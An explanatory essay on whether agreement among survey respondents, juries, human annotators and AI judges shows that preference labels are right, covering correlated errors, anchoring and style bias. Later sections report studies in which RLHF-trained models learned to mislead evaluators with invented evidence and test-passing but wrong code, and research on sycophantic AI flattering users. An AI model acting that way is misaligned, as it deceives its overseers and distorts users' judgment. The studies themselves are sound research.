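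A yes-or-no vote on one public programme, with a compulsory tax, can meet both conditions. If the programme is worth $50 to someone and would cost them $30, a yes vote can only help them, and if it would cost $70, a no vote can only help them. An open question about the most they would pay can give people a reason to misstate the amount. A supporter who expects to pay an average share of the cost might name a huge sum to get the programme approved, while another who expects to pay whatever they name might offer very little.

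Some experiments support the reply, and in five comparisons between surveys and referendums, the survey answers matched the votes well. But five is a small number, and programmes that reach a ballot are probably easier to think about than the distant losses for which courts most need the method.

Yes-or-no questions give people more reason to answer truthfully, but the results are less reliable. Each answer shows only whether someone's value lies above or below one amount. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) examined 120 data sets from such questions. In 22% of comparisons between two costs, a larger share of people said yes at the higher one. With an average of 71 people per cost, sampling error could explain much of this. On average, 23% still said yes near the top of the range, so the data contained little information about how much more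 those people would have paid. The resulting estimates of average willingness to pay were often imprecise and depended on the statistical method. By contrast, the answers that stayed stable in Switzerland came from an open question, a format that Johnston and colleagues criticise because it is not incentive compatible. A researcher who chose a format for its stability might therefore choose the one that gives people less reason to be truthful.

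Critics doubt that better incentives can solve the problem. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, lists three persistent faults: people overstate what they would pay, they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers often respond too little to how much of the good is offered. The last seems to Hausman the hardest to fix, because it suggests that many respondents have no settled value to report and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". Whitehead (2013) replied that Hausman had reviewed the evidence selectively and that the debate was still open. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* gives a practical reason to keep trying: ignoring the value people place on things they never use could seriously understate a loss.

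Incentives give people a reason to report a value honestly, so they can correct errors only when people have a value and are deliberately misstating it. If Hausman is right about how people answer, even an honest respondent would have no stable value to report.

### When two methods share an error

Economists can also compare survey answers with revealed-preference estimates, which are based on behaviour. In the travel-cost method, for example, they treat the money and time that people spend to reach a lake as the price of a visit. In 1996, Carson and three co-authors collected studies that had valued the same goods in both ways. Under one set of assumptions, the ratio of survey value to revealed-preference value had a mean of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.96, and a median of 0.75. The two sets of estimates were also strongly correlated, which is good evidence that both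 respond to something real, because the methods are so different.

The agreement between survey values and behavioural estimates is weaker evidence that either gives the right amount. Survey values were typically 0.89 times the behavioural estimates and 1.35 times cash payments, which would make the behavioural estimates about 1.5 times cash payments. The ratios come from different studies and goods, so this is only an illustration. But the travel-cost method can overestimate value in known ways. For example, people who recall a whole year of fishing report more trips than people asked every few months, and more trips imply a higher value.

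Researchers also have to decide what an hour of travel is worth, and a higher value raises the estimate. McCollum compared travel-cost estimates for deer hunting with cash sales in 1986. The two were statistically indistinguishable when an hour of travel was valued at 10% to 33% of an hourly wage. Without the cash sales, a researcher could not have known that these percentages were right.

According to Johnston and colleagues, Bishop and Heberlein reported in 1979 that goose hunters' stated willingness to pay for hunting permits was similar to a travel-cost estimate. Both were below the cash amounts for which hunters actually agreed to sell their permits. This does not prove that the two estimates were too low, because people usually ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. But it does show that two methods can agree and still differ greatly from a third. For the same reason,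 agreement between annotators and an AI judge is stronger evidence when the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

### Shared outrage and erratic awards

How much people agree also depends on the scale they are given. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) studied punitive damages, the extra sums that American juries award to punish a defendant. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county, according to their less technical account, *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997). Each participant read ten stories about customers who had sued a firm over an injury. The ten stories came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the firm and, in some cases, the harm. In every case the injured person had already received $200,000 in compensation.

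One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was and a second rated how severely to punish it, both from 0 to 6. A third named an award in dollars. The researchers then simulated juries by drawing twelve answers at random for each case and taking the median. They repeated this many times and calculated how well one set of 28 verdicts correlated with another.

| What the simulated juries decided | Correlation between sets of 12-person juries | Correlation between sets of 30-person juries | Correlation of 12-person juries with the median dollar award of all respondents |
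|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0–6 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Punishment, 0–6 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The juries agreed closely on which firms deserved more punishment but poorly on how much those firms should pay. For the case with the highest punishment rating, the median award was $2 million, but the middle 95% of simulated juries ranged from $500,000 to $15 million. The punishment ratings predicted the public's typical award slightly better (0.77) than a single jury's dollar award did (0.69).

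Sunstein and colleagues attribute the difference to the scales. Each end of the rating scale has a verbal description. The dollar scale begins at zero and has no upper limit, so two people who are equally angry can write down $300,000 and $5 million. The public shares a view of such cases that the dollar awards alone do not reveal. Low agreement can arise when people convert a common judgment into an unfamiliar unit.

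These correlations measure how similarly juries rank the cases, and individuals within each group still differed considerably. The cases were all about faulty products, and people might agree less about discrimination or environmental harm. Members of the simulated juries also did not deliberate with each other. The later book *Punitive Damages* reports experiments with more than 600 mock juries and over 8,000 people, in which moral judgments again agreed and dollar awards again varied widely. Deliberation tended to raise the awards. Exxon paid for the 1998 study, and the researchers state that the company bears no responsibility for their conclusions.

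High agreement on the 0–6 scale does not make the ratings a valid guide to damages either, because their validity depends on what damages are for. If the purpose is to express the community's condemnation, a shared sense of outrage is close to the right thing to measure. If the purpose is to deter careless firms, then by a standard economic argument the total payment should equal the harm divided by the chance that the firm has to pay. A firm that causes $200,000 of harm and has to pay in one case out of four should therefore pay $800,000 each time, of which $600,000 is punitive. Jurors can agree perfectly about how outrageous the firm was without considering that chance. Sunstein and colleagues accept that moral judgments might be the wrong basis for awards if deterrence is the goal.

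### Orderly prices from arbitrary numbers

Giving every jury the same reference case with an award attached could make dollar awards more consistent, but the reference may then determine the answer. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed how strongly an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including computer accessories, wine and chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that the experimenters might hold them to it in a real sale.

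Students whose digits from a government identification number were in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.09. For an average bottle of wine the offers were $27.91 and $8.64, and for a rare one $37.55 and $11.73. The top group would pay about three times as much as the bottom group for either wine, yet both groups priced the rare bottle at about 1.35 times the average one. Each group's prices looked sensible relative to each other, but their general level depended on the digits.

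Across six experiments, Ariely and colleagues found similar effects with simple experiences such as annoying sounds. They also report that the effect was not limited to cash prices and that experience with a good did not reduce it. They conclude that orderly demand curves, which show how much people buy at each price, need not reveal what consumers truly prefer. The size of the effect remains in doubt, because Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with sounds in 2014 and found a much weaker effect.

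Even a modest anchoring effect matters when interpreting agreement. The students' prices varied partly because their anchors varied. If everyone had seen the same arbitrary price, their answers would have been closer together, and a second survey with the same price would have produced a similar average. The price would have influenced them just as much, but comparing their answers could not have revealed its influence. A worked example in annotators' instructions could have the same effect if it shows a response with a score of 4 and everyone judges later responses against it. Such an example may be useful because annotators need a common understanding of the scale, but the agreement it produces is not evidence that 4 was the right score.

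### Paying the same for 2,000 birds and 200,000

The most famous evidence against contingent valuation is a survey in which a much larger benefit should have raised people's offers but barely did. William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers what they would pay for nets to keep migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were about $80, $78 and $88, so the implied value of a bird fell from 4 cents in the first group to less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

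These averages count against validity only because the quantities in the questions differed by up to a factor of a hundred. If all three groups had read the same question, the averages would have been good evidence of reliability. *Experimental Contingent Values for Reducing Environmental Damage from Oil Spills* describes another experiment from the same project and concludes from both experiments that the method does not give accurate values for such losses.

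Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, offer an explanation that also fits the punitive awards. They think people who answer in dollars are mostly expressing an attitude, such as distress about a bird covered in oil. That feeling may be strong and widely shared, but it hardly depends on whether there are 2,000 birds or 200,000. On this account, the survey consistently measures an attitude rather than the economic value of the programme.

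Critics of the bird study object to its wording. The questionnaire also described the numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the whole population. Respondents who considered these percentages could reasonably have treated the three programmes as almost the same, in which case similar offers would not show that they ignored quantity. The study also used brief interviews with shoppers, while the surveys its critics defend explain the programme much more carefully.

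Later research has weakened the general criticism. Enough studies have found higher values for larger programmes that Johnston and colleagues consider it largely established that the method can detect such differences. But a typical test requires only a statistically significant rise in the average. With enough respondents, an increase from $80 to $88 would pass. Economists disagree about how large the increase should be, because people can reasonably care less about each additional bird once they have paid to save many.

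## When agreement is evidence that the labels are right

Developers can seldom check preference labels against an independent measure such as cash payments, but there is a good argument for treating agreement as evidence that the labels are right. The argument assumes that each pair of responses has one right answer, that annotators choose it more often than chance, and that their errors are independent given that answer, so one annotator's mistake on a pair doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, frequent mistakes would cause frequent disagreement, so annotators who usually agree must usually be right.

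If each annotator is right with probability p, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate A is therefore

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If two annotators each pick the better of two responses with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At 73% agreement, about the rate among OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, p is either 84% or 16%. The higher figure follows only if annotators do better than chance.

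Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, applied the same reasoning to criminal trials, where nobody can look up the right verdict. In 290 American trials, the verdict the judge said they would have given matched the jury's 77% of the time. From this rate, the formula gives an estimated jury accuracy of 87%. Spencer thinks the true figure is probably lower, because judge and jury hear the same evidence, so some of their errors will coincide.

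Variation in difficulty also makes the formula overestimate accuracy. If 46% of pairs are so clear that every annotator gets them right, and annotators guess on the other 54%, two annotators will agree on 73% of pairs, but each will be right on only 73%.

When errors tend to coincide, 84% is therefore the highest accuracy that equally accurate annotators can have if they agree 73% of the time. This limit also follows from classical test theory, in which a label's correlation with the right answer cannot exceed the square root of the label's reliability. With evenly split labels, reliability is the kappa of 0.46, and the correlation is 2p − 1, where p is accuracy, so it cannot exceed √0.46, or 0.68. Assuming that errors are independent amounts to assuming that the labels reach this limit.

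### Condorcet's theorem and the Dawid–Skene model

The case for majority votes uses the same premises. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each annotator is right 84% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 93% of the time, and a majority vote among five is right 97% of the time.

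Annotators differ in skill, and in 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. The usual procedure starts with majority votes as provisional answers and measures how often each annotator departs from them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the annotators who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The model's key assumption, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that annotators' responses are independent given the true label.

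Under that assumption, agreement contains a surprising amount of information. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. If errors are equally likely in both directions, each pair of annotators satisfies

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For annotator 1, (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which gives an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for annotator 2 and 70% for annotator 3. In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, Pepe and Janes (2007) derived formulas of this kind for three medical tests and concluded that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

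### The same labels from a misleading cue

Suppose instead that annotators ignore quality and rely on a surface cue, such as length. They choose the longer response 84% of the time, and the longer response is the better one in exactly half of the pairs.

| | Annotators follow the right answer | Annotators follow the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 73% | 73% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Five annotators are unanimous | 42% | 42% |
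| One annotator is right | 84% | 50% |
| A majority of five is right | 97% | 50% |

A majority of five follows the cue 97% of the time but is right only 50% of the time. A researcher cannot distinguish the two cases from agreement data alone, because in both, something about each pair makes every annotator 84% likely to favour one side. Any given pattern of votes is therefore as likely in one case as in the other. A Dawid–Skene model would give an estimated accuracy of 84% in both, because its "true label" is whatever best explains why annotators agree.

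Kappa does not remove agreement caused by a shared cue such as length, because it corrects only for how often annotators use each label. If annotators chose the first response 84% of the time whatever the pair contained, they would agree 73% of the time, but expected agreement would also be 73% and kappa would be zero. Length, however, favours the first response on some pairs and the second on others. Both labels remain equally common, so expected agreement stays at 50%, and the agreement caused by length raises kappa just as real agreement would.

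Annotators who work separately can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that voters who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and surroundings. One response is to require independence only among items where these common causes are the same. But on items where the cue misleads, annotators are right only 16% of the time, so they no longer beat chance.

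A more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem allows for questions that voters tend to get wrong. If helpful circumstances are at least as common as equally misleading ones, larger groups are still at least as accurate as smaller ones. However, their accuracy approaches the share of questions on which circumstances help, plus half the share on which they are neutral. If the cue favoured the better response on 70% of pairs, one annotator would be right 64% of the time, and the majority of an unlimited number would be right 70% of the time.

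Consistent errors have caused such models to give wrong estimates in practice. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008), in *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, asked University of Maryland graduates about their worst grades in three differently worded questions, then checked the answers against transcripts. They also analysed the answers with a latent class model, the same type of model as Dawid–Skene. Spencer (2008) compares the results in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* On the first question, the model implied that 2.1% of people with a D or an F had failed to report it, but according to the transcripts, 26.2% had.

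The likely reason is that people who forgot or concealed a bad grade when answering one question also did so when answering the others, and the model counted their consistent denials as true. The model still correctly identified the worst of the three questions, which the researchers had deliberately made vague. Agreement can therefore help rank measures even when it greatly overstates their accuracy.

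### Right according to whom, and for what use

The argument also assumes that each pair has a right answer, and that this answer does not depend on how the annotators vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls the existence of a correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. This assumption is plausible when one response gives the wrong date for a battle, but much less plausible when both responses are competent poems, since judgments of taste may express desires that no fact makes correct.

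Even when there is a right answer, the question may be ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a presidential election, where voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. An annotator asked for the "better" response might look for the one most users would like or the one an expert would choose after checking every claim. The same labels could be 84% accurate by one standard and 50% by the other.

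Spencer faced this problem with juries. A verdict can be correct in the sense that it properly applies the standard of proof to the evidence in court, or in the sense that it matches what the defendant did. If a guilty person faces weak evidence, the correct verdict is "not guilty" in the first sense and "guilty" in the second. Spencer's estimate of jury accuracy is 87% in both senses, because the calculation uses only the verdicts. An annotator can likewise follow the instructions perfectly and still prefer a response with a factual error that nobody could notice without looking it up.

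The premises are easiest to defend when the right answer is whatever most people in some population would choose. A random sample of that population then gives independent votes on each pair, and a larger sample identifies the majority's choice more reliably. But if 84% of people side with the majority on every pair, the formula's result of 84% now measures how popular the winning responses are. Developers can use such labels to predict what users will pick if the annotators resemble those users.

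### Shared errors among AI judges

Developers often replace annotators with a panel of AI judges and keep the labels on which the panel agrees. The judges' independence is especially doubtful, because language models learn from much of the same text and companies train them in similar ways. In 2025, Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that on some benchmarks, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

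Several groups measured the problem among judges in 2026. They compared verdicts with reference answers, marked each judge's errors and calculated the average correlation ρ between different judges' errors. For n judges, this gives an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

This is how many independent judges would give an equally stable average error rate.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on preference pairs and on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small models that anyone can download with leading commercial ones (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a system that labels e-commerce data with 21 judge configurations. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang,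 Hou and Yang, 2026) collected several verdicts from the same judge.

| Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, sentence questions | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Nine models, preference pairs | 0.44 | 2.0 | Kohli |
| Ten judges from five small models, preference pairs | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Three leading models, preference pairs | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
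| 21 configurations, e-commerce data | 0.36 | 2.6 | *SynthAVE* |
| Five votes from one Qwen3 model | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 (from the formula) | Yang and colleagues |

The effective number describes only how stable the average is. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains that panels with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often their majority is right. Researchers therefore also need to measure accuracy directly.

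Unanimous verdicts were wrong far more often than they would have been if the judges were independent. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 sentence questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Over all 1,000 questions, the majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, adjusted for difficulty. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. A correlated panel can still be useful. The one in *SynthAVE* outperformed all of its members.

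Judges from different companies still tend to make the same errors. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Among leading models, Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the three averaged 71% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.60. Equally accurate judges with those figures would agree on about 84% of pairs, and the formula would then give an accuracy of 91%.

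Some of these "shared errors" may be mistakes in the reference answers. If 4% of the references were wrong and each judge was truly right 96% of the time, with independent errors, the judges would appear 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels hardly changed the correlation, but they report this for the ten weaker judges, whose errors far outnumber any mistakes in the references. They also used a version of the RewardBench test that Kohli avoided because language models had supplied some of its reference answers.

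Kohli's sentence questions provide firmer evidence because 100 people labelled each one. Even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of those people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on these questions. The estimate does not show that people share fewer biases than models do, because the reference answer was the human majority's choice and an error most people made would have counted as correct.

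### Correcting for shared errors

Better ways of combining votes help little if the judges share their errors. In Kohli's tests, the Dawid–Skene model was slightly less accurate than a simple majority on the main set of sentence questions (70.7% against 72.0%). The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between actual accuracy and that of simulated independent judges.

A statistician can instead add correlated errors to the model, but must know which annotators or tests share them. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) examined whether the data can be used to identify them. They simulated four medical tests, two of which had correlated errors, under 504 combinations of settings. The standard checks identified the correct pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other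 two tests 50% to 65% of the time, probably because the model treats the correlated tests' agreement as the truth and then cannot account for the agreement between the other two.

Albert and Dodd found that researchers can rarely tell which of several dependence models is right, even though the choice changes the estimated error rates. According to the US National Institutes of Health, their later work found that the choice matters little once the true answer is known for even a small percentage of cases. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. Without such examples, comparing several people, AI judges and other data can raise confidence in a result but cannot prove that any one judge is valid (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering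 involving Large Language Models*).

Another approach collects more information from each annotator. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, in which people give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. Each person earns a score for accurate predictions, and a second score that depends on whether their own answer is more common than the group predicted:

$$\text{score for answer } k = \ln\frac{\text{actual share choosing } k}{\text{average predicted share choosing } k}$$

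Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a confident response and 30% prefer a cautious one, but the geometric means of their predictions were 80% and 20%. The cautious answer scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and the confident one scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Prelec showed that people in a large group can expect to score highest by answering honestly if everyone else does. The proof assumes that they share the same background beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think.

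The scores reward honesty, not accuracy, so an annotator who sincerely prefers longer responses earns the most by choosing them. In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues went further and proposed accepting the "surprisingly popular" answer as correct. In this example, that is the cautious response. This method can overturn a mistaken majority if some annotators notice an error in the confident response and realise that most people will miss it, but the predictions can't reveal an error that no one notices.

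## Agreement on length, confidence and flattery

Annotators may agree because they share good judgment or because they all like long, confident or flattering answers, and agreement figures alone cannot distinguish the two. Researchers have therefore compared annotators' judgments with independent checks of the same responses, or varied one of these traits and observed how the judgments changed.

### Factual errors in confident answers

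In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same responses from 1 to 5. The researchers collected five sets of error labels for 200 pairs of responses and measured agreement with Gwet's AC1. It ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which they considered good agreement.

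However, AC1 can be high simply because one answer dominates. According to the crowdworkers' combined labels, only 4% to 8% of responses contained factual errors, depending on who or what had written them. When the crowdworkers agreed, they were therefore probably often agreeing that a response had no factual errors.

In a second experiment, the researchers instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. New crowdworkers checked the responses without seeing the instructions. The researchers also checked about 300 responses and treated their own labels as expert judgments.

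| Hidden instruction | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers missed many errors in every style, although they were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

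The expert labels may be biased, because the people who supplied them had designed the experiment and expected this result. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are not strictly unbiased. The sample was also small. The 300 responses were divided among five styles, including two that varied the complexity of the language, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about seven responses and could be chance. The difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be chance. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji relied less on after-the-fact checking by using answers with deliberate flaws. They also report a bias in how evaluators rated answers with factual errors.

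A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each response was, and these ratings correlated 0.68 with overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues did not determine whether assertiveness made responses seem better or better responses seemed more assertive. Factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did. The published agreement figures cover only the error labels, so they don't show how closely annotators agreed about quality.

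The researchers also planted some responses that answered a different prompt. These were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. This suggests that the crowdworkers' general impression of a response influenced every judgment they made about it, as seems to have happened when schoolchildren rated their classmates in the 1930s.

Pooling several annotators removes only some of their errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowdworkers check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and compared the results with labels from high-quality raters. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time on average, and a majority vote of five or six people was right 80.6% of the time. A majority vote of five people with that individual accuracy and independent errors would have been right about 90% of the time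 if every sentence had been equally hard. The gap shows only that people tended to make errors on the same sentences, since some sentences were surely harder than others and the researchers did not test the effect of confident wording.

They also gave annotators help from an AI fact-checker. Annotators relied on it too much when they could see its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. Showing every annotator the same verdict could therefore raise agreement even on sentences where the verdict is wrong.

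### Training on what convinces people

A shared weakness matters more if training makes models better at exploiting it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

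The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. The other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and choose the better of two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

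| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. On one programming problem, the trained model's wrong program passed every test that evaluators wrote for it but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

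Wen and colleagues also measured agreement on the programming task, where two evaluators' verdicts correlated 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the correct verdict. In classical test theory, 0.63 is the reliability of one evaluator's verdicts, which would allow a correlation with correctness of up to 0.79. The square of 0.49 is 0.24, so correctness accounts for about 24% of the variance in verdicts. Something else that evaluators share accounts for another 39%, and individual error for the remaining 37%. These shares are rough because evaluators gave their confidence in steps of 25%, while correctness is either yes or no.

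In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with whether the program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, so those two tests predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did. Most evaluators seem to have used the same shortcut, which made them agree and miss the same faults.

Time pressure probably contributed to the result. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument and might have accepted fewer wrong answers with more time. But lack of effort does not explain the change, because evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The models were also small by current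 standards. The imperfect rewards were the likely cause, because models trained on correctness itself became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

### Predicting labels from form alone

Researchers can also look for surface cues by testing how well a program predicts preference labels without judging what the responses say. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined five public label sets by training simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation, formatting, hedging words and short runs of characters. For the four sets that contained pairs, the predictor received both responses in random order and predicted the label. The researchers kept related items together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so that the predictor could not succeed by memorising them.

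| Label set | Origin of the labels | Pairs | Labels predicted from form |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Each response's role in the pair | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Each response's role in the pair | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Each response's role in the pair | 3,981 | 54.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. Only MT-Bench, which compares chat models on open-ended questions, provides direct evidence about human preferences. The other three sets are tests for reward models, and their labels record which response the makers designated as better. The fifth set, HelpSteer2, has no comparable figure because the version that Chen and colleagues used contained individual ratings rather than comparisons.

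RewardBench shows how difficult it is to remove a cue. It constrained the correct response to be no longer than the wrong one, to stop reward models from succeeding by favouring long responses. In the released data, the correct response is the longer one in only 40.3% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench instead presents each response in three levels of style and compares every combination, which leaves the predictor with much less to use.

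The MT-Bench result does not prove that form influenced voters. Suppose annotators check every fact and always choose the more accurate response. If stronger models write responses that are both more accurate and longer, the more accurate response might be the longer one in 67% of pairs. A program that picks the longer response would then predict 67% of the labels, even though no annotator considered length.

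A low score would also not show that annotators were unaffected by flattery or invented statistics, because counts of punctuation and hedging words cannot detect either one. The patterns that predict labels also seem to differ between datasets. Chen and colleagues could test a predictor from one dataset on another in only two cases, where its kappa was 0.16 and 0.11, compared with 0.35 within MT-Bench. They had expected human votes to be harder to predict from form than labels fixed by a response's role in the pair, but MT-Bench was the easiest dataset to predict. They cannot tell whether the theory behind that expectation is incomplete or whether people's preferences on this task are largely about length.

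### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, so a taste for long answers could change the ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group then running the site, describes an attempt to separate style from substance. The group added style to the Bradley–Terry model. In the simplest version, with length as the only style feature, the probability that model A beats model B is

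$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

where β_A and β_B are the models' strengths and z is the difference in length divided by the total length, then normalised. Dividing by the total means that 500 words against 520 counts as a small difference, while 20 against 40 counts as a large one. The coefficient γ measures how strongly length goes with winning when the models' strengths are held fixed.

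The full version also included headings, bold text and lists. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for the three formatting features were between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual, voters would choose the longer answer 56% of the time when two equally strong models differ by one unit in length.

The adjustment lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed in 1st place, and two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed tied for 2nd. The new ranks depended on which features LMSYS adjusted for. Claude 3 Opus ranked 14th when LMSYS adjusted only for length and 8th when it adjusted only for formatting.

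These results are observational, and LMSYS acknowledges that length may go together with real quality. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write more and also be right more often, so the adjustment would remove some of the credit it deserves. In 2025 the site's researchers extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) warn in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that positive tone may also go together with real quality. Votes on the site agree well with those of expert raters, but experts may like long answers too, so this agreement doesn't show whether longer answers are better.

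### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Researchers can learn more by randomly assigning people different responses. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model the researchers set up to be sycophantic or not.

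Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic models more and were 13% more willing to use them again. They also became more convinced they were in the right, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than after critical replies. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

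A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on quality ratings, which suggests that people were responding to the approval rather than the friendly tone. But in one experiment, participants rated identical replies 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale when told that a person, rather than an AI, had written them.

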